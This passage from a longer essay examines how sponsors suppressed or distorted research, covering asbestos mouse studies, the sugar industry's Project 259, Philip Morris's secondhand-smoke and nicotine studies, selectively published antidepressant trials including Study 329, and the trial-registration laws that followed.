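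Courts have been less willing to find a conspiracy. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that conspiracy verdicts against Owens Corning and Owens-Illinois could not stand. The Illinois Appellate Court reached the same conclusion about Pneumo Abex in several cases, beginning with *Rodarmel v. Pneumo Abex, L.L.C.* (2011). To win such a case, a victim has to prove that companies agreed with one another to deceive people, which is much harder than proving that a finding disappeared from a report.

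### What the mouse result could have supported

When Gardner reported his mouse experiment, there was little published evidence on asbestos and lung cancer. *Pott and the prospects for prevention*, a 1975 lecture, traces how that evidence grew. Few people took much notice of Lynch's case in 1935. In 1949 the British factory inspector E. R. A. Merewether reported lung cancer in 13.2 per cent of post-mortems on people with asbestosis, against 1.3 per cent for silicosis, a similar disease caused by silica dust. Richard Doll proved the link in 1955, when he found that heavily exposed factory workers died of lung cancer at ten times the normal rate.

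Gardner's result could have appeared twelve years before Doll's. It would not have shown that asbestos causes cancer in people, and without controls it was only weak evidence that it does so in mice. But it would have given another laboratory good reason to repeat the experiment, and anyone with employment and death records good reason to count cancer deaths among asbestos workers. The Quebec file suggests that some had already occurred.

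Other researchers also lost the benefit of Saranac's methods. Lynch ran his own mouse experiments for years, and by 1957 he and his colleagues had found many tumours but had not said whether they were malignant. When Schepers visited in 1962 to advise them, he found that their mice had been breathing clumps of asbestos instead of separate fibres.

The second experiment pointed to a cancer risk at a dust level that employers considered acceptable, so publishing it in the mid-1950s would have called the dust limit itself into question.

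An earlier mouse paper might not have led anyone to act, and would probably have speeded up research more than regulation. Järvholm and Burdorf (2024), in *Asbestos and disease*, date prominent coverage in the major medical journals and textbooks to the late 1960s and the first bans to the early 1970s, more than fifteen years after Doll's proof. Lilienfeld attributes hundreds of thousands of deaths to the delay in warning people, but that figure covers the industry's conduct as a whole, and nobody can say how many of those deaths an honest Saranac report would have prevented.

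### Project 259

The sugar industry's Project 259 has no known final result because its sponsor stopped paying for it. Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz (2017) reconstructed the project from internal industry documents in *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia*. The sponsor, a trade body called the Sugar Research Foundation, had secretly paid for a 1967 review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that played down the evidence linking sucrose, or ordinary sugar, to heart disease. The reviewers had dismissed animal experiments as having little value on this question, but in 1968 the foundation started Project 259, which was an animal experiment.

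The sponsor wanted to know whether gut bacteria explained why sugar and starch seemed to affect blood fats differently. It paid W. F. R. Pover, at the University of Birmingham in England, $29,304 between June 1968 and September 1970 to find out. He raised rats in sterile isolators, so that they had no gut bacteria, and fed them a high-sugar diet. He then planned to let bacteria colonise the same rats and feed them sugar again. If their triglycerides, a type of blood fat, rose only in the second stage, that would suggest the bacteria were responsible. He also planned to try a starch diet.

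His equipment arrived late, and by June 1969 he had done only preliminary work, but he had noticed that rats on ordinary feed excreted more of a substance that inhibits beta-glucuronidase than rats on sugar did. Other scientists had linked high levels of this enzyme in urine to bladder cancer. In August 1970 he reported that, in the main experiment, triglycerides had fallen sharply in the germ-free rats on sugar, to levels that did not overlap with those of rats on ordinary feed. He needed about twelve weeks beyond the end of his grant to finish. In September John Hickson, the foundation's head of research, told industry executives that the project's value was "nil", and the foundation did not extend the grant. Kearns and colleagues could find no publication of the work. The interim findings stayed in the industry's files until the paper by Kearns and colleagues came out 47 years later.

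The findings were weaker than the mention of cancer suggests. Pover had seen a difference in an enzyme inhibitor but no tumours. Ordinary feed, which contained fish meal, soya and yeast, differs from a high-sugar diet in much more than its starch. The triglyceride result has a similar flaw if the comparison rats had normal gut bacteria, as Kearns and colleagues describe in their summary, because then both the diet and the bacteria differed. But the industry had reason to fear even a hint of cancer. Under a 1958 American law, regulators could withdraw a food's "generally recognized as safe" status if the food caused cancer in animals. In October 1969 they had withdrawn that status from cyclamates, a rival sweetener, because of bladder tumours in rats.

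The Sugar Association, the industry's American trade body, has replied that the study was late and over budget. The documents confirm that it was late. The equipment was delayed, and the foundation had already extended the grant once. Cost is a less convincing reason to stop so close to the end. At the rate Pover had been spending, twelve more weeks would have cost about $3,000, a tenth of what the foundation had already paid. However, Hickson was reviewing all the foundation's projects during a reorganisation, and by "nil" he may have meant that the work was scientifically worthless or only that it was no use for selling sugar.

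Kearns and colleagues think it plausible that the foundation meant to prevent publication, but they acknowledge they don't know why nothing was published. Pover hoped to find another funder and may have failed, or he may have finished the work and had nothing publishable. In a 1974 report, the foundation stated that triglycerides had risen in sucrose-fed rats with normal bacteria, which is close to what the last stage was supposed to test. Either those figures came from other rats or Pover got further than the surviving letters show. The documents establish that the sponsor knew the interim findings, reported them only internally and refused to fund the work's completion, but they don't establish its motive.

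### A veto and an unfinished study

A sponsor with a veto can see the final result before deciding whether to block publication, but someone then has to keep a bad result hidden. At Saranac, that took years of letters and a flight to South Africa, and people kept or remembered enough for outsiders to reconstruct what happened. The veto can also be read in the contract, as can the approval clauses that some outside evaluators of AI models accept.

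A sponsor that ends a study early has to decide from partial results, so it may stop one that would have turned out in its favour. Stopping early also leaves it with much less to hide. Nothing in the documents shows that the sugar foundation forbade Pover to publish, but an unfinished experiment is hard to publish, and a sponsor can nearly always give a respectable reason for stopping, such as a late delivery or a reorganisation.

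Stopping some studies early can also bias the overall results of those that sponsors let finish. Suppose a product has no effect, and its maker stops every study in which the product looks harmful at the halfway point. The maker will stop about half the studies. The rest, even if completed and published honestly, will on average make the product look better than it is by a little over half a standard error.

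A contractual right to publish would have protected Gardner from his sponsors' veto, but it would have done little for Pover, who needed a sponsor to commit the money for the whole experiment before anyone saw the first results.

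## Tobacco companies' laboratories and lawyers

The asbestos companies controlled Gardner's results through a contract, whereas Philip Morris, the American cigarette maker, owned laboratories in Cologne and Richmond, Virginia. Its lawyers decided much of what those laboratories released.

Philip Morris withheld findings on how toxic secondhand smoke is and what nicotine does to the brain. It could not hide that smoking causes disease, because outside scientists widely accepted this before the company began its own biological research. The industry responded to those scientists by publicly casting doubt. In a 1972 memo, quoted by SourceWatch, an industry publicist described the strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

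### The laboratory in Cologne

In 1968 Helmut Wakeham, a vice-president of Philip Morris, argued that the company needed its own biological data so that outside findings would not surprise it. *The whole truth and nothing but the truth* (Diethelm, Rielle and McKee, 2005) uses internal documents to trace what followed. The chief executive had serious reservations about doing such research in America but thought that contract work in Europe carried little risk. When INBIFO, a German laboratory, came up for sale in 1970, Wakeham recommended it as a place to do "some of the things which we are reluctant to do in this country". Philip Morris bought it through a Swiss subsidiary to hide its involvement.

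Under a 1972 plan, Philip Morris decided which studies INBIFO would run, but the results went to a Swedish professor, Ragnar Rylander, who summarised them for Thomas Osdene in Richmond. Rylander was officially a consultant to the Swiss subsidiary. From the 1980s Philip Morris paid him $150,000 a year, according to *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society*. In 1977 a researcher in Switzerland wrote a letter suggesting that samples be posted straight to Cologne. An executive told him to keep sending them through the subsidiary, offered a dummy address as an alternative, and asked him to retrieve every copy of the letter. A handwritten note, which court documents attribute to Osdene, advised sending important papers to his home, where he would act on them and destroy them.

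The arrangement also kept most of Philip Morris's staff ignorant, which helped in court. In March 1980 William Dunn, who managed the company's psychology research, described the industry's defense in lawsuits brought by the families of dead smokers. The defense was that the industry knew of no relationship between smoking and disease, and that its laboratories did no work on biological systems.

INBIFO was by then about to start a long series of experiments on sidestream smoke, which drifts off the burning tip of a cigarette and makes up most of what a bystander breathes. In a 21-day experiment reported in 1982, it exposed some rats to sidestream smoke and others to mainstream smoke, which the smoker inhales, from the same type of standard cigarette. Both groups were exhausted after each day's exposure. The rats that breathed mainstream smoke recovered by the next morning, but the others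 still had shaggy fur and whistling, rattling breath. They also had worse damage to the lining of the nose. Rylander wrote to Osdene that January about lesions in areas that mainstream smoke did not affect.

The researchers compared the two kinds of smoke at equal weights of particles. They estimated that mainstream smoke would have to be two to four times as concentrated to match the effects of sidestream smoke on the rats' weight, feeding, temperature and breathing. A later paper, *Sidestream cigarette smoke effects on cardiovascular responses in conscious rats*, puts the difference at two to six times per gram, depending on the effect measured.

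Philip Morris was denying that passive smoking did any harm while it had good evidence that, gram for gram, bystanders were breathing the more toxic smoke. That doesn't mean a bystander is in more danger than a smoker, since a roomful of air dilutes the smoke a bystander breathes. A three-week experiment also can't show much about cancer or heart disease. Irritant gases may explain some of the damage to the nose, since particles are only part of smoke and the later paper reports 15 to 300 times as much ammonia in sidestream smoke as in mainstream smoke.

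Diethelm and colleagues found more than 800 INBIFO reports on sidestream smoke from 1981 to 1989. These covered fewer than 800 experiments, because one experiment could produce several reports. INBIFO's researchers apparently published nothing on the subject until 1994, and even then left out the important toxicity findings. They did publish papers that were more useful to the company. One linked lung cancer to green tea, and others questioned the value of cotinine, a breakdown product of nicotine that researchers use to measure exposure to other people's smoke.

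INBIFO also ran experiments privately before others ran them in public. A document from about 1989 describes how this work let Philip Morris predict the result of one experiment and therefore recommend that the German cigarette manufacturers' association go ahead with it. An experiment chosen this way could be conducted and reported honestly and still be part of a biased selection of results.

Two of the three researchers who uncovered this were anti-smoking campaigners, and Rylander had sued them for libel over their statements about his industry ties. A Geneva court found in December 2003 that the statements were true. The three researchers' paper also includes a letter that counts in the company's favour. In it, a senior executive asked colleagues in 1997 to make sure that INBIFO's completed studies of environmental smoke went to journals. By then the 1982 results were fifteen years old,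 and outsiders could piece them together only after lawsuits had opened the company's files.

### Nicotine and the rats in Richmond

Within weeks of describing the industry as doing no biological research, Dunn had a new animal laboratory. Victor DeNoble, a psychologist he had recruited, ran it from April 1980. DeNoble described the work under oath, as an unpaid government witness in *United States v. Philip Morris*, in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*. He was helping to look for a nicotine substitute that would act on the brain in the same way without harming the heart. Staff brought the rats in at night or very early in the morning, and for about two years DeNoble could not discuss the details of his work even at the company's research meetings.

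DeNoble needed a way to test whether a drug is a reinforcer, meaning that an animal will keep working to get it. Each rat had a tube in a vein and a choice of two levers, one that did nothing and one that delivered a dose of nicotine. At least three published studies had already tested nicotine in rats this way, but they had used food to get the animals started, which made it hard to tell whether the rats wanted the drug. DeNoble's group avoided using food by giving each dose over 3 to 4 seconds instead of 11 to 13.

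The rats learned to press the nicotine lever and kept pressing it, more often when each press delivered less nicotine. They stopped taking nicotine when the group gave them mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine in the brain, but not when they were given hexamethonium, which blocks it only outside the brain. The rats therefore kept pressing the lever because of nicotine's effect on the brain.

Deseret News reported in *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine* that the researchers had concluded that nicotine was addictive, but DeNoble makes a weaker claim. He regards self-administration as one sign that a drug may be addictive, but not enough evidence by itself. The experiment's 18 rats worked less hard for nicotine than rats do for cocaine, though he also points out that alcohol is a weak reinforcer in rats.

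Philip Morris approved the paper in January 1983, after a review that, by DeNoble's account, included the company's legal department. The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it and planned to print it in September. In July his managers told him to withdraw it. He remembers them saying that the work was sensitive and the timing was wrong. They also stopped him from presenting the results at a conference.

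During that year company lawyers spent about six months in the laboratory, copying its documents. In November the president of Philip Morris USA came to watch the rats and asked whether this meant that nicotine was addictive. A company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer. In April 1984 DeNoble's manager ordered him to stop the experiments and kill the animals. DeNoble says the explanation was that the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. When he returned the following week to open a safe, the data were gone.

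His managers had encouraged him to publish a study in which rats showed no change in behaviour when he took them off nicotine. Scientists then regarded withdrawal symptoms as a classic sign of dependence, and a memo recommending his promotion called the finding the most important result for Philip Morris and the industry. The managers refused him permission to publish a study in which rats developed a tolerance to nicotine, which is evidence of dependence.

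DeNoble had signed a confidentiality agreement with no end date. He asked again for permission to publish in 1985, and the company refused again. In 1986 he sent two papers to *Psychopharmacology* anyway. One, on where nicotine acts in the brain, had already gone to press when a company lawyer threatened action. He withdrew the other, the self-administration paper, for the second time. No journal had published it when he gave his evidence, some two decades after the first withdrawal.

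The journal's reviewers had read the paper, and DeNoble had sent a draft to Jack Henningfield, a colleague from his postdoctoral years who later led clinical pharmacology research at the federal institute on drug abuse. But other scientists could not read or build on the unpublished manuscript. In March 1994 David Kessler, head of the Food and Drug Administration, revealed the study's existence at a congressional hearing (Los Angeles Times, 1994). DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele testified to Congress on 28 April, almost eleven years after the first withdrawal.

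### What only the companies knew

The self-administration paper would have strengthened a case that outsiders were already building. Experts told Deseret News in 1994 that it would have been the first and best of its kind, though earlier rat studies make "first" harder to defend than "best". The Surgeon General declared nicotine addictive in 1988 without it, so publication could have brought that conclusion forward by five years at most. Evidence on sidestream smoke also came from outside the company. Published tests on bacteria have found that particles in sidestream smoke are more likely to cause mutations than those in mainstream smoke.

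DeNoble's work on acetaldehyde, another component of smoke, was kept more secret and was arguably a bigger loss to science. Small doses of nicotine or acetaldehyde alone didn't interest rats, but the same doses combined kept them pressing the lever. Managers gave acetaldehyde a code name and considered the findings too confidential to publish, but they wanted to know which ratio of the two was most reinforcing. Preliminary results suggested equal amounts.

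A colleague then tried to predict cigarette sales from how much of each substance a brand delivered. DeNoble recalls that the predictions were more than 80 per cent accurate, and notes of the meeting give 96 per cent. Neither figure proves much, since popular brands could resemble one another for other reasons. DeNoble does not know whether the company ever used the research in a cigarette, and to his knowledge nobody had published it by the time of the trial.

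Outsiders also could not know what the companies believed. A 1963 Brown & Williamson document described nicotine as addictive and concluded that the firm was "in the business of selling nicotine". In 1994, seven tobacco chief executives told Congress that nicotine was not addictive. A jury deciding whether a company had lied would need the 1963 document, even though a pharmacologist studying whether nicotine is addictive would not.

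### Research under legal privilege

A plaintiff suing Philip Morris could demand DeNoble's reports because they were ordinary company documents. In 1990 the company asked the law firm Shook, Hardy and Bacon whether American litigants could also obtain the files INBIFO kept abroad, and the firm said they could. Legal privilege could offer more protection, provided that lawyers had commissioned or supervised the research.

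American courts do not treat scientific information as privileged just because somebody gave it to a lawyer. But a company can still claim privilege, and its opponent must then challenge the claim without having read the document. Even a weak claim can delay disclosure for years, since a judge may have to review the disputed papers, and a plaintiff may run out of money or die of a fatal disease in that time.

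Lawyers who supervise research can also wait for the results before deciding whether to keep them secret. They can disclose a study that helps their case and call the scientist as a witness, or keep the report in their files if it hurts. This is a form of selective publication, in which a court may see only the favorable studies.

In a passage reproduced by PBS, the court in the Haines case described "special projects" at the Council for Tobacco Research, the industry body that advertised its support for independent science. Tobacco lawyers helped direct the scope of these projects, which were meant to find expert witnesses and develop evidence for lawsuits and congressional hearings. The companies replied that the projects were privileged because they were entirely separate from the advertised research.

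That defence has some basis, since anyone facing a lawsuit may hire scientists to prepare a case, and nobody expects the defendant to publish their findings. But it works only if the companies are open about which scientists are working for them, and Judge Gladys Kessler, who tried *United States v. Philip Morris*, found that often they were not. *In Tobacco Conspiracy, Lawyers Were Key* (2006) quotes a passage saying that the lawyers found friendly witnesses, subsidised them with research grants and often hid their links to the industry. They also devised policies for destroying documents and made "baseless" claims of privilege.

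### The companies' defence and Kessler's ruling

The government had sued under the civil part of a racketeering law. The companies argued that any fraud had ended long ago and that their 1998 settlement with the states already prohibited them from repeating it. This was a serious argument because the remedies available to Kessler were meant to prevent future violations.

She nevertheless ruled against the companies in August 2006. Intent is hard to prove from one memo, but she had a record covering about fifty years. She found that the companies had suppressed, concealed and terminated research to maintain their public positions on smoking, protect themselves from lawsuits and avoid regulation. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* lists her finding that they "concealed and suppressed research data and other evidence that nicotine is addictive". An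 appeals court later upheld the main part of the decision.

Philip Morris's conduct during the case also weakened the claim that misconduct lay in the distant past. In 2004 the court imposed a $2.75 million sanction on the company for failing to preserve evidence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the breaches involved eleven executives and officers "at the highest corporate level".

The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* described the sanctions against the companies as minor, and Kessler complained that an earlier appeals ruling had limited the sanctions she could impose. She ordered the companies to publish corrective statements, but signs carrying them did not go up in shops until October 2023. She also ordered the companies to keep releasing internal documents from American smoking and health lawsuits for 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United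 States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2006).

### The archive

The documents had been coming out for a decade, mostly through lawsuits. Members of Congress also obtained some and put them on the public record, including internal research plans printed in the Congressional Record (1995). A settlement with Minnesota obliged six companies to open millions of pages to the public in depositories in Minnesota and Guildford, England, before the separate 1998 settlement with the states put most companies' papers online. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *RICO Privilege Downgrades Collection* holds documents that the companies first withheld from the government in the racketeering case as privileged or otherwise protected. The companies gave up many of these claims when the government challenged them, and lost others in court, but this doesn't show what share of all their claims was bad.

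Anyone can search the archive for a laboratory or a scientist and follow the names from one memo to the next, which is how Diethelm and colleagues reconstructed INBIFO's history. Each page has its own number, so readers can look up a quotation and read it in context. Outsiders can also re-examine the companies' experiments, as *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered* did with Philip Morris's safety tests of cigarette ingredients. Researchers still use the archive. A bibliography from the American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation lists a July 2026 paper that draws on it to study the industry's influence on breast cancer research.

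The most sensitive findings were the least likely to leave a trace in the archive. Ian Uydess, another former Philip Morris scientist, said that results from Osdene's programmes were sometimes reported by word of mouth. INBIFO's product reports went back to Cologne after the company had reviewed them. Historians therefore have to fill some of the gaps with testimony. Documents confirm the restrictions on DeNoble's reports, the refusal of 1985 and the legal threats of 1986, but his testimony is the main evidence for what the president and the lawyer said in front of the rats.

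## Antidepressant trials and the reporting laws that followed

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had held the full results of antidepressant trials for years, whereas historians could reconstruct the tobacco companies' research only after lawsuits had opened the files. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must tell the FDA beforehand which trials it will rely on and how it will measure success in each. It must later submit the results, along with raw data that the agency's statisticians can reanalyse. These requirements stop the company from leaving a failed trial out of its application or switching to a more favourable measure after seeing the results.

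### The journals and the FDA's files

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's files on antidepressant trials with what doctors could read. Turner had once reviewed drugs for the FDA. His team collected the agency's reviews of 74 short-term, placebo-controlled trials of 12 antidepressants that it approved between 1987 and 2004. The trials included 12,564 adult patients. Reviews of the four newest drugs were on the FDA's website, and colleagues had obtained the others through freedom-of-information requests. The team then searched databases for a journal article on each trial. When they found none, they asked the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter with a deadline.

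The FDA counted a trial as positive if the drug clearly beat placebo on the main measure chosen in advance. Turner and colleagues sorted the rest into negative trials and questionable ones, such as those that failed on the main measure but did well on several others. Few of the journal articles identified the main measure, so the team used the first comparison with placebo reported in the results section.

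| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The published articles covered 51 antidepressant trials and presented 48 of them (94 per cent) as positive. The FDA's files covered 74 trials, of which the agency had judged 38 (51 per cent) positive. Eleven of the articles presented as positive a trial that the FDA had not judged positive. If they had reported the FDA's verdict, 37 of the 51 published trials (73 per cent) would have been positive. Leaving trials out therefore raised the positive share from 51 to 73 per cent, and rewriting results raised it to 94 per cent.

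In all 11 rewritten trials, the main measure had shown no significant benefit. Nine of the articles omitted that result, and two gave it less prominence than a favorable secondary result. A reader has little chance of noticing, because the article looks like a report of a successful trial.

The articles also made the drugs look more effective than they were. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's benefit as an effect size, which is the difference between the average scores on drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation. The overall effect size was 0.41 in the journals, 32 per cent higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11 to 69 per cent. In the FDA's data, the published trials had an average effect size of 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15.

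If patients' scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.31 means that the average patient on the drug did better than 62 per cent of those on placebo. At 0.41 it would be 66 per cent. The difference is small for one patient, though it could matter to somebody weighing a modest benefit against side effects. It matters more to a researcher planning the next trial. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.41, a trial needs about 93 patients in each group. If the true effect is 0.31, the same trial has only about a 56 per cent chance of detecting it, and the researcher may end up with another null result that goes unpublished.

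All 12 drugs still beat placebo when the team combined the FDA's data, but the missing trials had obscured how large the benefit was. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reuses the data, the share of trials left unpublished ranged from zero for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 67 per cent for bupropion. But every drug had at least one trial that was never published or that an article had recast as a success.

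Turner and colleagues could not tell which of the missing trials sponsors had deliberately withheld and which had gone unpublished for other reasons. They also excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so they probably counted as unpublished a few trials that had appeared in some form. Published and unpublished trials were about equally large, so small size does not explain why some went unpublished. Bad design is also a weak explanation, because well-funded companies had run these trials to international guidelines. Turner and colleagues argue that the companies owed the patients who took part a public reason for not publishing.

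The companies and the FDA had the results, while doctors and patients had only the journals unless they filed a freedom-of-information request. The FDA approved the oldest of the drugs, Prozac, in December 1987, so some of these gaps may have lasted twenty years before Turner published the comparison.

### Four newer drugs

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the exercise with four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA again judged half of the trials positive, 15 out of 30, and all 15 appeared in journals. Of the other 15, seven appeared as the failures they were. That is 47 per cent, compared with 3 out of 36 for the older drugs. (The 2022 paper gives the older figure as 4 out of 37, which makes little difference.)

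The exaggeration of the benefit had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. It disappeared when the team counted only doses the FDA had unambiguously approved, but those doses had done well in trials, so there were fewer negative results to withhold.

Two of the four drugs accounted for all eight of the badly reported trials. Five were trials of vilazodone that never reached a journal. A later review, which found them in the FDA's documents, called them "astonishingly unfavorable". The other three were trials of desvenlafaxine. One was never published, and the other two appeared only in a joint article that combined their data and highlighted a significant benefit. That result depended on a different method of allowing for patients who dropped out. When Turner and colleagues combined the same two trials by the original method, they found no significant benefit. The article did report each trial's null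 result, on the fifth page of its results section.

### Study 329

Turner's counts show a pattern but not the motive behind it. An internal document gives the motive for a related set of trials, which tested one of the 12 drugs, paroxetine, in adolescents. SmithKline Beecham, which became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in 2000, sold paroxetine as Paxil in North America and Seroxat in Britain.

SmithKline Beecham ran Study 329 in the United States, with 275 adolescents, and Study 377 mostly in Europe and South America. It issued the final report of Study 329, *A Multi-center, Double-blind, Placebo Controlled Study of Paroxetine and Imipramine in Adolescents*, in November 1998, the same week as the report of Study 377. According to the New York Attorney General's *Complaint*, filed in June 2004, paroxetine did not significantly beat placebo on either main measure in Study 329, but it did on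 three of the five secondary measures and on one that the company added to the analysis. In Study 377 it made no significant difference on any measure.

The Canadian medical journal CMAJ (2004) obtained a confidential 1998 paper in which the company's medical affairs team advised on how to handle these results. The team considered them "insufficiently robust" to support an application for approval to treat depression in young people, and recommended managing their release to limit any commercial damage. It planned to present the favourable data from Study 329 at a conference and then publish a full article. The team wrote that stating that the trials had not shown efficacy "would be commercially unacceptable" because it would "undermine the profile of paroxetine".

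GSK's spokeswoman told CMAJ that the memo drew an inappropriate conclusion and was "not consistent with the facts". She said the company had given regulators all the safety data they required and had informed doctors through posters, abstracts and other publications. This is partly true, since the company presented information from Study 377 at a medical convention in 1999. But a conference poster reaches few of the family doctors and paediatricians who prescribe antidepressants, and the company had still not published the study by June 2004.

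The article on Study 329, whose authors included two company employees, appeared in 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*. It concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" in adolescents. A product manager sent it to the sales force and wrote in the accompanying memo that the drug showed "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety". By then a third trial, Study 701, had also failed. Placebo did slightly better than the drug on the main measure, and the company did not publish that trial either.

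The FDA had never approved paroxetine for children, but American doctors may prescribe approved drugs for unapproved uses. In 2002 they wrote about 2.1 million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents, nearly 900,000 of them for patients whose main diagnosis was a mood disorder. The Attorney General put GSK's sales from those mood disorder prescriptions at about $55 million.

The trials also recorded suicidal thoughts and acts, which the company listed under "emotional lability" alongside crying and mood swings. In Study 329, such events occurred in six patients on paroxetine (6.5 per cent) and one on placebo (1.1 per cent). If the drug made no difference, a split at least this unfavourable to it would occur by chance about one time in 15, so this trial alone left room for doubt either way. The other two trials pointed in the same direction. Across all three, possibly suicidal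 behaviour was about twice as common on the drug, which a doctor who knew only the published trial could not have seen.

The company did not seek approval for adolescent depression, which also kept the trials out of the FDA's files until 2002. Those files did include the failed trials in adults. In 2002 the company submitted the reports as part of an application to treat children with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In June 2003 the British regulator, which also had the data by then, advised doctors not to give paroxetine to depressed patients under 18. It estimated that the risk of self-harm and possibly suicidal behaviour was 1.5 to 3.2 times as high on paroxetine as on placebo.

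GSK then wrote to British doctors that its trials had failed to show efficacy. According to the New York Attorney General, it sent no such letter to American doctors. In its US press release, GSK said only that there was no evidence of a higher suicide risk in adults and that nobody in the trials of young people had killed themselves. Doctors had been without the full results for about four and a half years, from the final reports to the British warning.

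The complaint contains a prosecutor's allegations rather than court findings, but it quotes the company at length. GSK had told regulators in 2003 that all three trials "failed to separate paroxetine from placebo overall". *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) notes that GSK has since had to post online the results of all the trials it sponsors. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that in 2012 the company agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges. One allegation was that it had helped to prepare and distribute a misleading journal article on Study 329.

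*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial's data. It reported that depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, and that differences of this size among the trial's three groups could easily be chance. Suicidal thoughts and behaviour and other serious harms increased on paroxetine. The researchers could not have found these harms from the company's tables alone. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, they had the original case forms for 34 per cent of the participants, and could reclassify events that the company had filed under milder headings. One of the researchers, Jon Jureidini, had long campaigned against the 2001 paper, so he was hardly neutral, but their finding on efficacy matches what GSK had told the regulators.

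The 2001 paper is still on sale. The journal attached an expression of concern to it in September 2025, after a lawyer sued for its retraction, but did not state what the concerns were. By then other papers had cited it 451 times, some approvingly. Demasi reports in *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329* that a judge dismissed the suit because the lawyer lacked standing. The lawyer has since filed another, in which he asks only that the publisher warn customers before they pay. The journal's own review was still unfinished in April, when Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) came out.

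### Reboxetine and lorcainide

Turner's method covers only drugs that the FDA approved, because the agency did not publish its reviews of the others. Reboxetine, a Pfizer antidepressant, was sold in Germany and Britain but not in the United States. In his book *Bad Pharma*, the British psychiatrist Ben Goldacre describes prescribing it to a patient after reading the published trials, as evidence-based medicine requires. Those trials showed the drug working well.

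Most of the data were missing from those publications. Germany's institute for assessing medicines asked Pfizer for its unpublished trials, but the company did not supply them at first. Pfizer handed over most of the missing data after the institute announced that it could not find proof of any benefit in such incomplete evidence. In 2010 the institute's researchers reported in the *BMJ* that, on the full evidence, reboxetine was no better than placebo and worse than the antidepressants in Prozac's class, one of which Goldacre's patient could have taken instead.

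This is one of the few cases in which withholding results had the effect that the unravelling argument predicts. Unlike an individual doctor, the institute knew that the trials existed, counted the missing results against the drug, and advised the bodies that decide what German health insurers pay for.

Leaving a negative result unpublished can do harm even when nobody has a commercial reason to hide it. In 1980 British researchers tested lorcainide, a drug that suppresses irregular heartbeats, in patients who had probably had a heart attack. Many more patients died on the drug than on placebo. The trial was small and designed to study heart rhythm, so the researchers attributed the extra deaths to chance. The manufacturer then abandoned lorcainide for commercial reasons, and few people were interested in an article about a drug that would never reach the market.

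The researchers published the lorcainide result in 1993, thirteen years later, and acknowledged that it might have served as an early warning. Doctors had prescribed related drugs for much of the 1980s. These were the deadly drugs in Holman and Bruner's example of industrial selection. The lorcainide result was a file-drawer case, so a law that punished only deliberate concealment would not have led to its publication.

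### Registration and the 2007 law

Registration makes a trial public before anyone knows how it will turn out. Before enrolling the first patient, the sponsor enters the trial in an open database, stating the design, the main measure and the expected finishing date, and the trial receives a number. Outsiders can then see if results are missing and check whether the main measure in any published article is the one the sponsor chose at the start. In terms of Dye's model, registration raises the probability that a result exists to nearly 1 once the finishing date has passed.

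The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but sponsors were slow to use it. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. According to Turner and colleagues, registrations rose by 73 per cent in five months of the following year. The rule worked because companies wanted the good publicity of publishing successful trials. They could not know beforehand which trials would succeed, so they also had to register those that would fail.

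Journals could still reject null results, and sponsors could still choose not to write them up. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 dealt with this by requiring sponsors to register most later-stage trials of drugs and devices and to post a summary of the results in the registry. Sponsors normally have a year after collecting the last data on the main measure, though they can ask for more time. They must post the summary whatever the result and whether or not a journal publishes the trial. A later rule extended this requirement to products that the FDA has never approved, so the sponsor of an American trial of a drug like lorcainide would now have to report the deaths even if the manufacturer had lost interest in the drug.

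A sponsor who misses the deadline risks fines that mount up daily after a formal notice. Researchers with federal grants can also lose funding.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that registration changed what researchers report. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements against heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main measure, but few of the 25 published later did.

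One explanation is that researchers used to pick the main measure after seeing the data, and could no longer do so once they had to register it in advance. Choosing among measures produces false successes just as choosing among trials does. If a useless treatment has a 5 per cent chance of looking good on one measure, it has about a 23 per cent chance of looking good on at least one of five independent measures.

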